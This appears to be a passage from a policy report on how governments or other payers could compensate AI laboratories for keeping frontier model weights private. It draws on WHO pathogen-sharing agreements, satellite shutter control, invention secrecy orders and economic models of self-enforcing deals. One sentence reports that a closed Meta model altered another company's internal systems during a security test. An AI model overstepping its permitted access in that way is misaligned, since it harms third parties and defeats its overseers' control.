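This kind of bargaining power disappears once someone else can supply the virus. In 2016 Brazilian law held up access to samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that negotiating with Brazil became unnecessary when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could easily get samples.

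A vaccine maker needs only one country to share a virus, so it can look for another supplier, but someone paying for AI restraint needs every developer with an equally good model to withhold its weights. An AI holdout would therefore be in a stronger bargaining position than Brazil was, at least until another developer released the weights of an equally good model and made the holdout's restraint worthless.

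### The 2011 influenza framework

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Rich countries had resisted binding obligations to provide vaccines in exchange for viruses. The framework is not a treaty, and puts its enforceable obligations in contracts between WHO and the companies and laboratories that receive the viruses. It works as follows:

1. A country sends WHO's laboratory network an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic.
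2. The network studies the virus and can pass it to a company or university. A public database records the transfer, and a notice with the shipment tells the recipient to sign a contract with WHO.
3. The recipient chooses what it will provide from a list. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options, such as donating vaccines, reserving them for WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
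4. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution in cash.
5. If a pandemic comes, WHO calls in the promised vaccines, drugs and tests.

The WHO model contract sets the standard vaccine donation or reservation at 10 per cent of production, but lets a company negotiate between 5 and 20 per cent. It requires binding arbitration for disputes. A recipient may normally pass the virus only to others who have signed a contract. In 2019 WHO's members extended the contract requirement to some indirect uses of the viruses, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

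WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists agreements with 15 vaccine and antiviral makers, two large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 academic and research institutions. The institutions don't have to offer anything in return, but 29 have offered something, mostly training.

The totals in the table come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

| Benefit | Amount | When WHO receives it |
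| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual contributions | $350 million | Already collected |
| Vaccines | About 11% of future pandemic production | In the next influenza pandemic |
| Antiviral drugs | Up to 5 million courses of treatment | In the next influenza pandemic |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | In the next influenza pandemic |

The cash comes to about $23 million a year, which WHO has used to strengthen laboratories, disease surveillance, drug regulation and planning in 86 countries. *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the only functioning system of its kind in public health. That is fair for the cash, but there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the companies will deliver the vaccines.

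If the world's factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, 11 per cent would give WHO 440 million. WHO would be entitled to them as they were made, which matters because Indonesia had feared being last in the queue. But developing countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so most people there would still have to get vaccines some other way.

Other customers besides WHO also have contracts. Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics* describes an agreement that reserves 85 million doses from the British company GSK for 12 European countries. If production falls short, a company may be unable to supply all its customers.

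### Vaccine hoarding

Governments have repeatedly put their own people first when vaccines were scarce. Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, reports that when a new strain of H1N1 influenza spread around the world in 2009, countries with cases shared their viruses without demanding anything in return. Rich countries then bought nearly all the vaccine that companies could make.

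They pledged donations only after learning that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the disease was fairly mild. On 17 September the United States promised to donate 10 per cent of its supply. On 28 October, after production problems, it said that Americans at risk would have to be vaccinated first. Australia told its own manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, so even a rich country that had placed an order could have to wait.

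The same thing happened on a larger scale with COVID-19. Many rich countries signed advance contracts for several doses per person. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. One reason was that India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, halted most vaccine exports in March 2021 to protect its own supply. The supplier's deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

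The National Academies' *Influenza Vaccine Access and Financing* cites a 2021 call for wealthy countries to donate 1 billion doses to COVAX by September and another billion by mid-2022. By then, COVAX depended on the generosity of governments that had bought the doses it needed.

Poorer countries already wanted binding terms in 2009, and COVID-19 later gave them a recent and very harmful example of what can happen without such terms. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Algeria, speaking for African countries, said a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who provide the samples. Indonesia said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

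### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system is meant to extend the exchange of samples for benefits beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its current production of vaccines, treatments and tests to WHO. It would reserve up to another 10 per cent at affordable prices, depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity, according to Munoz Tellez (2025), writing for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

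The 20 per cent figure also appeared in an early draft. Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, found the same split between donations and affordable sales there, although it was only one option. Since 2025 the members have mostly argued about an annex that would set out how the system works, and the agreement can't take effect without it.

Much of the dispute is about contracts. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. These states want access to pathogens to depend on enforceable promises from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries warned that strict contracts covering even the earliest research could slow that research, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. They want the annex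 to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate individual agreements later.

The EU's chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

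Countries also disagree about who should hold the samples and genetic data. The African countries propose keeping them with national or regional institutions and requiring manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The EU would build on existing laboratories and databases, with several kinds of access.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling access gives countries much power, since companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. Proving which sample a company used may also be impractical. Love would instead have governments impose the obligations when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell its product, because a company needs that permission no matter where it got the pathogen.

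In May 2026 the members extended the talks by a year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They plan further rounds in January, February and March and hope to finish by WHO's annual assembly in May 2027. Then 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it comes into force. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, stopped taking part in January 2025, when President Trump began withdrawing it from WHO.

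### What carries over to AI

A country that sends out a virus sample gives up almost all control over it. Others can grow the virus or publish its genetic sequence, and the country cannot take the sample back if the promised vaccines never come. A developer or state paid to withhold AI weights is less exposed. It permanently loses the months when publishing the model would have been worth most, but it keeps the weights and can still release them if the payers break their promise. That threat weakens as other models catch up, which gives dishonest payers a reason to delay.

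WHO's contracts make companies directly responsible for what they promise. Payers could sign similar contracts with laboratories such as Moonshot or Z.ai, and provide chips or access to closed models only after the laboratories sign. Breaches would be easier to prove than under the influenza framework, because a release of weights is public, while a vaccine maker may have got its virus from any of several sources.

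WHO's limit on passing viruses to outsiders could also be a model for a contract on AI weights. Instead of forbidding all sharing, the contract could let a laboratory share its weights with selected researchers who sign the same terms. However, one of them might leak the weights.

A contract with the company providing the benefits is less reassuring, because the company's government may stop it from delivering them. India stopped COVAX's supplier from delivering, and the US government stopped Anthropic from doing so for its foreign customers in June 2026. WHO's model contract lets the parties set the rules on unforeseeable events, and a company would probably rely on those rules if its government banned exports. An AI holdout should ask in advance whether an order from the provider's government would excuse the provider from its obligations.

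A country could apply Love's idea of enforcing promises at the point of sale by letting an AI company sell in its market only if the company honoured its promises of access. This might deter a company from saving money by giving the holdout a worse service, but it would do little against a government order that had already stopped the company from selling there.

The vaccine promises are shares of production, so they do not depend on knowing which virus will cause the next pandemic or how many doses factories will make. This suggests a way to promise access to AI even though any particular model will soon be obsolete. A provider could promise the holdout 2 per cent of the computing capacity it uses to serve customers, and let the holdout use that capacity to run any model the provider sells. If the provider's capacity doubled, the holdout would get twice as much, and the promise would cover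 new models automatically.

The arrangement would not cover models the provider kept for its own use. Like the vaccine promises, it would also be least reliable in an emergency, when everyone wants more. The parties could at least agree beforehand whose use the provider would cut first.

**Distrust.** Indonesia did not change its policy when it and five other countries were offered $18 million in 2007, and poorer countries still demand contracts despite promises of help after COVID-19. A holdout that remembers the June order is likely to be just as wary of a promise of access as a "trusted partner". When Indonesia spoke about knowing each side's commitments, it spoke for a group of developing countries that includes China. China might want different terms for AI, which it also supplies, but it is unlikely to accept a vaguer promise from Washington than the group wants from drug companies.

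The influenza framework took more than four years to negotiate after Indonesia's refusal. Talks on the Pandemic Agreement began after a decision in December 2021, so the process will have taken over five years even if the annex is finished on time. The lead among open-weight models has recently changed hands about once every seven weeks. At that pace, it would change hands about fifteen times in the two years between the agreement's adoption and the deadline for its annex. A developer that kept its weights private while waiting for a deal on this timetable would lose nearly all the value of its current model, so it would have little reason to wait.

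An AI deal could be much quicker to negotiate, because it might need only a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies, while WHO has nearly 200 members. It could also cover models that don't exist yet. WHO doesn't negotiate new contracts for every strain of influenza, and it reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years. An AI contract could similarly cover every model that passed a set test of dangerous capabilities, with the test revised every few months.

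The parties would still have to agree on the test. WHO's members were still debating the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" at their eighth round in September 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Another year of talks would not make influenza viruses less useful to vaccine makers, but in that time an AI developer might publish the weights that the payers wanted it to withhold.

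## What could a government offer its own firms?

A government that wants its own developers to withhold weights can sign a contract with each of them, without needing a treaty. The United States might do this for its own safety or to have something to offer China. The release gain, G, gives an idea of the cost. For the earlier example of a laboratory that spends $600 million a year on research, G was $30 million in the middle case and $168 million in the high case.

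### Contracts, computing time and tax credits

A government could pay more for AI services from companies that keep their frontier weights private. American companies currently cut their prices to win government customers. OpenAI waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month for American public bodies and halves their usage charges until the end of 2028 (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). More than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. If the government paid the waived fee for a million users in return for OpenAI keeping its weights private, it would spend $180 million a year, slightly more than the high estimate of G.

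The announcement mentions no condition on weights, and adding one could leave agencies with worse software if the best model for a task came from a company that publishes its weights. Nvidia publishes models partly to sell chips, so a contract to supply chatbots would give it little reason to stop.

Subsidised computing time is less useful in a deal with an American company than in one with Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips. An American company can buy any chips it can afford, so the computing time is worth about its market price, and a cash payment would work just as well. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, a government would have to provide about 1,400 chips for a year to match a G of $30 million.

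A tax credit worth 5 per cent of research spending would also give the laboratory $30 million. But every company that met the terms could claim it, including those that would have kept their weights private anyway. If those companies spent $40 billion a year on research, the government would give up $2 billion to change one laboratory's decision. Many AI companies lose money and owe no income tax, so the government would have to pay them the credit in cash.

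### Protection from lawsuits and antitrust law

Congress could cap the damages a developer owes for harm done with its model, provided the developer keeps the weights private and monitors use. If a developer expects a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $3 billion lawsuit, full protection is worth $30 million a year to it. The government spends nothing, but the people harmed may go without compensation, and the developer has less reason to be careful.

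Closed models do cause harm. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems during a security test (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Liability protection that covered such accidents would be hard to defend. Narrower protection, perhaps only against claims over what customers do with a monitored model, would be worth less to the developer.

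The government could also let competitors agree not to publish weights. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and a joint promise to withhold a free product would be an obvious target. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that laboratories fear antitrust scrutiny even for cooperation on safety, and that Anthropic has asked regulators what they allow. An article in the online law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that the same fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in a joint exercise in 2025.

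Permission to coordinate could be valuable. In the earlier example, a closed laboratory made an extra $60 million in yearly profit because it could charge higher prices once its rivals stopped publishing. However, American laboratories could not raise their prices much while Moonshot and DeepSeek kept publishing, so permission from Washington alone would be worth far less.

### Buying exclusive rights

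The United States has paid a company to keep information from the public before. In 1999 Space Imaging launched Ikonos, a commercial satellite whose pictures showed details about a metre across. The company's licence let the government stop it from taking or selling pictures in wartime, a power known as "shutter control". Broadcasters had promised to challenge this power in court the first time the government used it.

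When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the area. UPI (2001) reports that the agency paid $20 per square kilometre for at least 10,000 square kilometres, renewed the contract monthly and could end it at any time. The satellite's operator could not release the images without the agency's consent. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* puts the price at $1,912,500 a month.

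The Pentagon paid for more than secrecy, because it could also use the pictures and share them with new allies without revealing what its spy satellites could do. Despite the purchase, ImageSat, a company partly owned by the Israeli state, kept selling somewhat less detailed pictures about two weeks after taking them, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. Reporters Without Borders called the contract "disguised censorship", while Space Imaging called it a solid business transaction.

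A government could similarly buy the exclusive right to publish a model's weights and let the developer keep selling API access. A monthly contract would let the government stop paying once another open model caught up, which may happen within weeks. As with the satellite pictures, it would have to buy separately from every company with a close substitute.

### Compensation for secret inventions

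The two sides negotiated the price of the satellite pictures, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American government can impose secrecy first and discuss compensation later. The patent office screens every application for inventions that might endanger national security if published. If a defence agency asks for a secrecy order, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year in peacetime, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately breaks it faces up to two years in prison.

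The law on compensation, in the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, works as follows:

1. Once the patent office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the inventor can ask the agency to pay for the damage caused by the order, for the government's use of the invention, or for both.
2. The agency can negotiate a full settlement.
3. If they fail to agree, the agency can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair.
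4. The inventor can sue for the rest.

If an agency decided that a secrecy order had cost an inventor $30 million, it could pay at most $22.5 million without a settlement. Maune (2012) objects in *Patent Secrecy Orders* that the agency that sets the value also has to pay. After five years of negotiation over a secret bombsight, the Defense Department offered the manufacturer $30,000. The company rejected this as "grossly inadequate" and won the right to royalties in court.

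Inventors who sue only over the secrecy, not over government use, usually find it harder to win compensation. Courts require proof of actual damage, which is difficult to provide for a product they were not allowed to show to customers. One inventor had to keep a system for identifying vehicles secret for 15 months in 1970 and 1971. He claimed to have lost ground to competitors, but the court awarded him nothing, partly because he had never built the system and no American market for it had developed.

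Agencies can also delay, as when the Army gave another inventor no substantive answer for nearly three years. Between 1945 and 1979 the Defense Department received only 29 claims for compensation and paid nine of them. Secrecy orders are far more numerous, with 6,471 in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. None of the 356 new orders that year applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before.

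The Act covers patent applications, so it gives the government no power over weights that a developer posts online. Congress could write a similar law for weights, but under the same test of damages, a court would probably call a laboratory's lost contributions from outsiders speculative and award it nothing.

Maune would drop the requirement to prove damage and let a separate board set a reasonable royalty. The board would consider how useful, new and important the invention was and what it cost to develop. For AI weights, development costs would be easy to check, but a price based on them would be far too high, because a developer that withholds its weights can still recover those costs by selling access.

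### Prizes and patent buyouts

A government could instead announce a fixed prize for any developer that trains a frontier model and keeps it private. The economist Michael Kremer warns in *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) that if the government paid a fixed reward for every invention in a successful product, General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claim the reward. A laboratory could likewise train five slight variations of one model and claim a prize for withholding each. A prize would work better for something a laboratory has to achieve, such as a reliable way to remove dangerous capabilities from a model before publishing it.

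Kremer wanted to pay inventors what their work was worth and then let everyone use it. France did this in 1839, when it bought the patent on an early form of photography from Louis Daguerre and his partner in exchange for pensions, and made the process free to use almost everywhere except England. Kremer's scheme uses an auction to find the price:

1. Companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
2. The government estimates from the bids what the patent is worth to a private owner. It multiplies this by a markup of two or more, because inventions usually benefit society more than they benefit their owners.
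3. The inventor can accept this price or keep the patent.
4. If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free for all. In a few cases chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so that companies have a reason to bid honestly.

Suppose the third-highest bid is $80 million and the highest bid is typically 1.25 times the third. With a markup of two, the government offers $80 million × 1.25 × 2 = $200 million.

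Kremer thinks the main problem is perhaps that inventors could bribe bidders to bid too much. If the government sells only one patent in twenty, a bidder who offers $100 million too much has an expected loss of at most $5 million, while the inventor might gain $200 million if the price depended on that bid alone. Kremer therefore bases the offer on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three companies. Bidders may also offer too little, because they fear that an inventor who knows more than they do will sell only the disappointing patents. The markup reduces this problem by making inventors willing to sell good patents too.

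The government may also cheat. In 1802 South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had Whitney arrested, though the legislature later reversed its decision.

Later writers disagree about how much to rely on auctions. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* uses sales to guide the buyout price and accounts for inventors who inflate their sales. *Audits, Markets, and Patents* favours combining market tests with audits.

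Kremer's scheme would need a large change before a government could use it to keep weights private. If companies bid for the right to publish a model, the random sales would give that right to the highest bidder, who would presumably use it. Publishing one model in twenty could be enough to defeat the purpose of withholding the others. The markup would make no sense either, because it rewards the inventor for the public benefits of free use, and the government would be paying to prevent free use.

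An auction might still help to measure G. Companies could bid for the right to run the model as a closed service for a year. Only an occasional auction would end in a real sale, and the winner would then have to keep the weights private. The government could use the bids to estimate what a closed version could earn, which is the most uncertain part of G. But only a few companies could bid, and Google might earn more from the model than its developer could. The government would then overestimate the developer's profit from staying closed and offer too little. Most laboratories would also strongly object to handing their weights to a competitor, even if only one auction in twenty ended in a sale.

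### American policy favours release

An American payment to withhold weights would have to outweigh several existing incentives to release them. One comes from the Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House has not published the framework, but people briefed on it told Axios in August 2026 that it covers only closed models. Developers submit a model for a review of up to 30 days and limit their own employees' access to it during that time. The framework reportedly also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

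A 30-day delay would cost a developer about 22 per cent of the revenue a model would have earned, if the model starts losing commercial value on the day it is finished and its revenue halves every twelve weeks. In the middle case, the profit from staying closed would fall from $90 million to about $70 million, and G would rise from $30 million to $50 million. The real effect is probably smaller, because a developer can prepare for the launch during the review. The framework may also leave out many companies with less advanced models.

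MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. The campaign defended open models in general after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones over alleged copying of American models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule had also exempted published weights from its controls.

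The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection as a further reward for release. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as Chinese theft of their models. The institute, a conservative think tank, would limit it to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. It argues that software developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It says these developers then depend on companies that must obey Beijing's laws and content rules, and on models that are easier to manipulate.

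The government could offer the same protection to laboratories that withhold weights. A laboratory cannot accept both offers for the same model, so anyone proposing this offer would have to persuade Congress to reject the other.

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and tools for training, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, protect customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders keep up with attackers. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They also appeal to American leadership and warn that restrictions could drive innovation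 overseas, though they never name China.

Public money already supports fully open models through grants such as the National Science Foundation's, and Hedlin's proposed prize fund would add far more.

### Signs of a change

Open models' exemption from the review may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August they were considering extending the review to open models. This would remove open models' timing advantage, but it would not provide any payment for withholding weights.

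OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks and other critics reply that such rules could protect the two companies from competition. OpenAI's position is complicated, since it also signed the July letter.

Open-weight AI was also missing from the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission may mean little, because the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

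The framework could not restrain Chinese laboratories even if it covered open models, because it relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy would require open and closed models from every country to pass safety tests before entering the American market. He thinks the present exemption gives up leverage the United States could use in talks with China. A government could combine his threat of exclusion with payments, and would then have to offer less.

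### Payment and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that block publication before it happens. A ban on releasing weights might fail if weights count as speech, but nobody knows whether they do.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech. On that view, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and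 went no further than necessary.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, since the constitutional question is still open.

Payment avoids much of this uncertainty because a developer can refuse the money. A developer that accepts has little reason to sue, and courts have enforced voluntary agreements that restrict publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for the review he had agreed to.

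But the government cannot attach whatever conditions it likes to a benefit. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against California for denying a tax exemption to veterans who would not sign a declaration of loyalty. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS. The court explained that the government may decide what its own money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

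If weights count as speech, a government could probably require a developer to withhold a model it trains with a grant of computing time. Making the grant conditional on the developer publishing no frontier weights at all, including those of models it trained with its own money, would be much riskier. So would a general tax credit for staying closed, since it would favour companies that don't publish. Buying the rights to a particular model looks safer, provided officials do not threaten a developer that refuses. MacCarthy considers the present review "voluntary in name only", because a company that declines may face export controls. A court might take the same view of a payment that came with a similar warning.

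### What China could offer its laboratories

The Chinese government is less likely to be blocked by its courts and has more ways to reward a company. It can encourage state-owned banks to lend to a laboratory, tell ministries and state-owned companies to buy its services, and give it priority for scarce chips. Local governments already hand out vouchers for computing time. The government can also help a company get the approvals it needs to offer chatbots to the public or sell shares.

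Some of these favours would cost the state almost nothing. If state-owned companies gave a laboratory the size of Z.ai an extra $120 million of business, at a gross margin of 25 per cent, the laboratory would gain $30 million in profit, enough to cover the middle estimate of G. The companies might get a worse model than they would have chosen, but no cost would appear in the government's budget.

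A laboratory could hardly refuse such an arrangement, so the government might be able to offer less than G. The laboratory's researchers could still leave for a company that lets them publish. Foreign governments would also struggle to tell whether Beijing had compensated its laboratories or simply ordered them not to release weights. If they paid Beijing for restraint, they would probably have to judge the result by whether new weights appeared and let Beijing decide how to share the money.

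## How can payment be spread over time when release is irreversible?

A laboratory that is paid in full up front to keep a model private can publish the weights the next day and keep the money. If the payers instead wait until the model is obsolete, the laboratory gives up the gain from release first and has to trust them to pay. Instalments can reduce both risks. The size of each instalment depends on how quickly the gain from release, G, falls.

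### The payment rule

On any date, the laboratory can release the model and gain whatever G is by then, or wait and collect the payments still to come. Money it has already received doesn't affect the choice, because it keeps that either way. It will therefore go on withholding only if:

value of the payments still to come ≥ G on that date

This must be true on every date, since the laboratory needs only one day to publish. The condition is hardest to meet just after a payment, when the laboratory has banked the money and has less left to lose. If the payers want to pay no more than necessary, they can make the two sides exactly equal at those moments. Each payment then comes to:

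payment = fall in G since the last payment + interest on G over that time

Suppose G is $300 million and halves every six months, and ignore interest. The payers pay $150 million after six months, $75 million after a year, $37.5 million after eighteen months, and so on. The amount still to come equals G both at signing, when it is $300 million, and after the first payment, when it is $150 million. The payments total $300 million, nearly all of it paid in the first three years.

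Neither side risks much under this schedule. If the payers miss the first payment, the laboratory is $150 million worse off than if it had released the weights at the start, but it can still release them and gain the remaining $150 million. Monthly payments would cut this possible loss to about $33 million. If the laboratory publishes just after a payment, the payers have paid only for the time it withheld the weights.

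If G never falls, each year's payment is only the interest on G. At 10 per cent, the payers owe $30 million a year for as long as they want the weights kept private. After ten years they have paid $300 million and still owe $30 million for the eleventh. The relevant interest rate is the laboratory's own, so a loss-making company that discounts the future at 30 per cent would want $90 million a year.

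A real G would contain some of each kind of gain. Gains from hosting might halve about every twelve weeks, faster than in the first example, but a reputation for openness may last for years. If $100 million of the $300 million came from lasting gains, the payers would owe $10 million a year for them long after the other instalments had shrunk to almost nothing.

G can also rise. If the other open developers stopped publishing and G rose to $250 million after six months, the remaining $150 million in payments would no longer be enough. The payers could keep a margin above G, or tie the payments to the number of comparable open models.

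The payers will want to stop once the remaining payments exceed the restraint value, W, of the time left. This can happen suddenly, because W falls when others publish comparable models. Zhang reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risks. But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so paying OpenAI to withhold gpt-oss would have bought little protection of that kind. A contract could end automatically when somebody else publishes an equal model. The laboratory might accept this fairly readily, since its G would usually fall at the same time.

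### Each new model starts the bill again

Suppose the laboratory finishes a new model every six months, and each has a G of $300 million that halves every six months. If the gains from releasing different models add together, the payers owe $150 million at the end of the first half-year, $225 million at the end of the second and $262.5 million at the end of the third. The bill approaches $300 million per half-year, or $600 million a year.

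The payment every six months would be half as large if releasing the newest model made the older ones pointless to release. When the second model arrived, the payers would still owe $150 million for the first, so they would need to promise only another $150 million to bring the total owed back to $300 million. They would then pay $150 million every six months for as long as the laboratory kept training new models.

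A flat fee covering all the laboratory's models would be better than a separate price for each, because separate prices would reward the laboratory for finishing models more often. Either arrangement may lead others to seek payment. The payers can stop more easily than someone paying to protect a forest. If they stop after five years, the laboratory can publish everything it has withheld, but most of those models will be so old that few people want them.

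### Why later payments do more work

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies the same problem in a general form. A principal, such as an employer or a lender, deals repeatedly with an agent, such as a worker or a borrower. The principal has to honour the current agreement but can walk away before the next one, while the agent can break even the current agreement. A series of agreements is *self-enforcing* if the agent never gains by breaking one and the principal always expects at least to break even on the rest of the relationship.

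A wage gives the worker a reason to behave well only until it is paid, so a wage promised for the fifth year can motivate the worker through all of the first four. Efficient agreements therefore delay the agent's reward. If money can pass freely between the two sides, Ray finds an initial phase in which the agent gets little or none of the surplus, followed by a mature phase in which the agent gets all of it. The initial phase is longest when the principal has the most bargaining power and disappears when the agent has all of the bargaining power.

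A payer could follow this pattern by offering a laboratory modest amounts of computing time at first and much more in later years. But the payer would then have a reason to leave the agreement just as the larger payments began. Ray answers that the pattern can survive if other agents see how the principal behaves, or if replacing the agent is expensive. If a government paid four laboratories, the other three would see how it treated any one of them. It also couldn't replace one with a cheaper laboratory, because the cheaper laboratory's restraint would not stop the first from publishing its weights. The government could still decide that it no longer needed any of the four.

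In Ray's examples, the agent's temptation to cheat does not fade with time. If G falls quickly, the payments can fall too and still satisfy the rule. Ray also assumes that both sides are equally patient, and mentions other work in which an impatient party should get its rewards early. A small laboratory short of cash is impatient, which favors early payment, but it also needs a reason not to publish, which favors later payment. Ray does not settle which consideration matters more.

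### Why payers may wait too long

The payers discussed so far have wanted to start the deal, but *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) explains why payers might keep putting it off. In its main example, a buyer wants a tropical forest left standing. While the owner isn't cutting, the buyer already has what it wants, so it has no reason to hurry. But an owner who expects no payment will cut, and an owner who expects payment soon will wait, which removes the buyer's reason to pay.

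Harstad concludes that neither side can follow a predictable plan. The buyer pays at an uncertain time and the owner cuts at an uncertain time, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting. With the model's constant values and equal protection costs, the yearly rates are:

rate of buying = r × C / (P − C)

rate of cutting = r × P / (E − P)

Here r is the interest rate, C is what the owner gains by cutting, P is the price and E is what the buyer loses if the forest is cut. For AI weights, C corresponds to G and E to W.

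Suppose G is $300 million, W is $1 billion, the price is $600 million and interest is 10 per cent a year. The laboratory loses $30 million of interest on G by waiting a year, which is exactly offset by a 10 per cent chance of being paid the price, $300 million more than G. The payers save $60 million of interest by waiting, which is exactly offset by a 15 per cent chance of release, when they would lose $400 million more than the price. Release is therefore more likely than purchase, although both sides would gain from a deal.

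| | Yearly rate of purchase | Yearly rate of release | Chance of an eventual purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One payer, price $400m | 30% | 7% | 82% |
| One payer, price $600m | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Five payers, price $600m | 10% | 27% | 27% |

The third row assumes that each of the five payers would lose $1 billion from a release. More people would benefit from restraint, but each hopes that another will pay. A higher price also does harm by making the buyer slower to pay and the owner more willing to hold out. Harstad finds that the owner has no reason to make the forest more valuable to the buyer, but a strong reason to make cutting more profitable, for instance by building roads.

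The forest in this model keeps the same value from year to year. If G, W and the price all halved every six months, waiting would cost the laboratory, and save the payers, about fifteen times as much. Both rates would rise in proportion, so one side or the other would typically act within about three months instead of four years. The chance of a purchase would still be 40 per cent.

A deadline could help. If the laboratory were certain to publish on 1 March unless someone paid, the payers would pay in February. Harstad doubts that such deadlines hold, because once the date has passed both sides would rather set a new one. A threat to publish an AI model may be somewhat more credible than a threat to cut trees, since the laboratory loses part of G with each month of delay. The result also depends on the buyer being able to avoid negotiations, because if the two sides had to meet, they would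 agree at once.

Harstad also compares buying a forest with leasing its conservation. After a lease ends, the buyer and owner go back to waiting for each other, so longer leases do better. Under a lease, the owner goes on protecting the forest, which may be much cheaper than having a foreign buyer do it. The published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), concludes that leasing is better only when the gain from cutting and the buyer's protection costs are both large. A foreign government would find it hard to guard weights in Beijing or Hangzhou, so it would probably have to use a lease there. The need to lease matters less for weights than for a forest, because a two-year lease could cover nearly all of a model's useful life.

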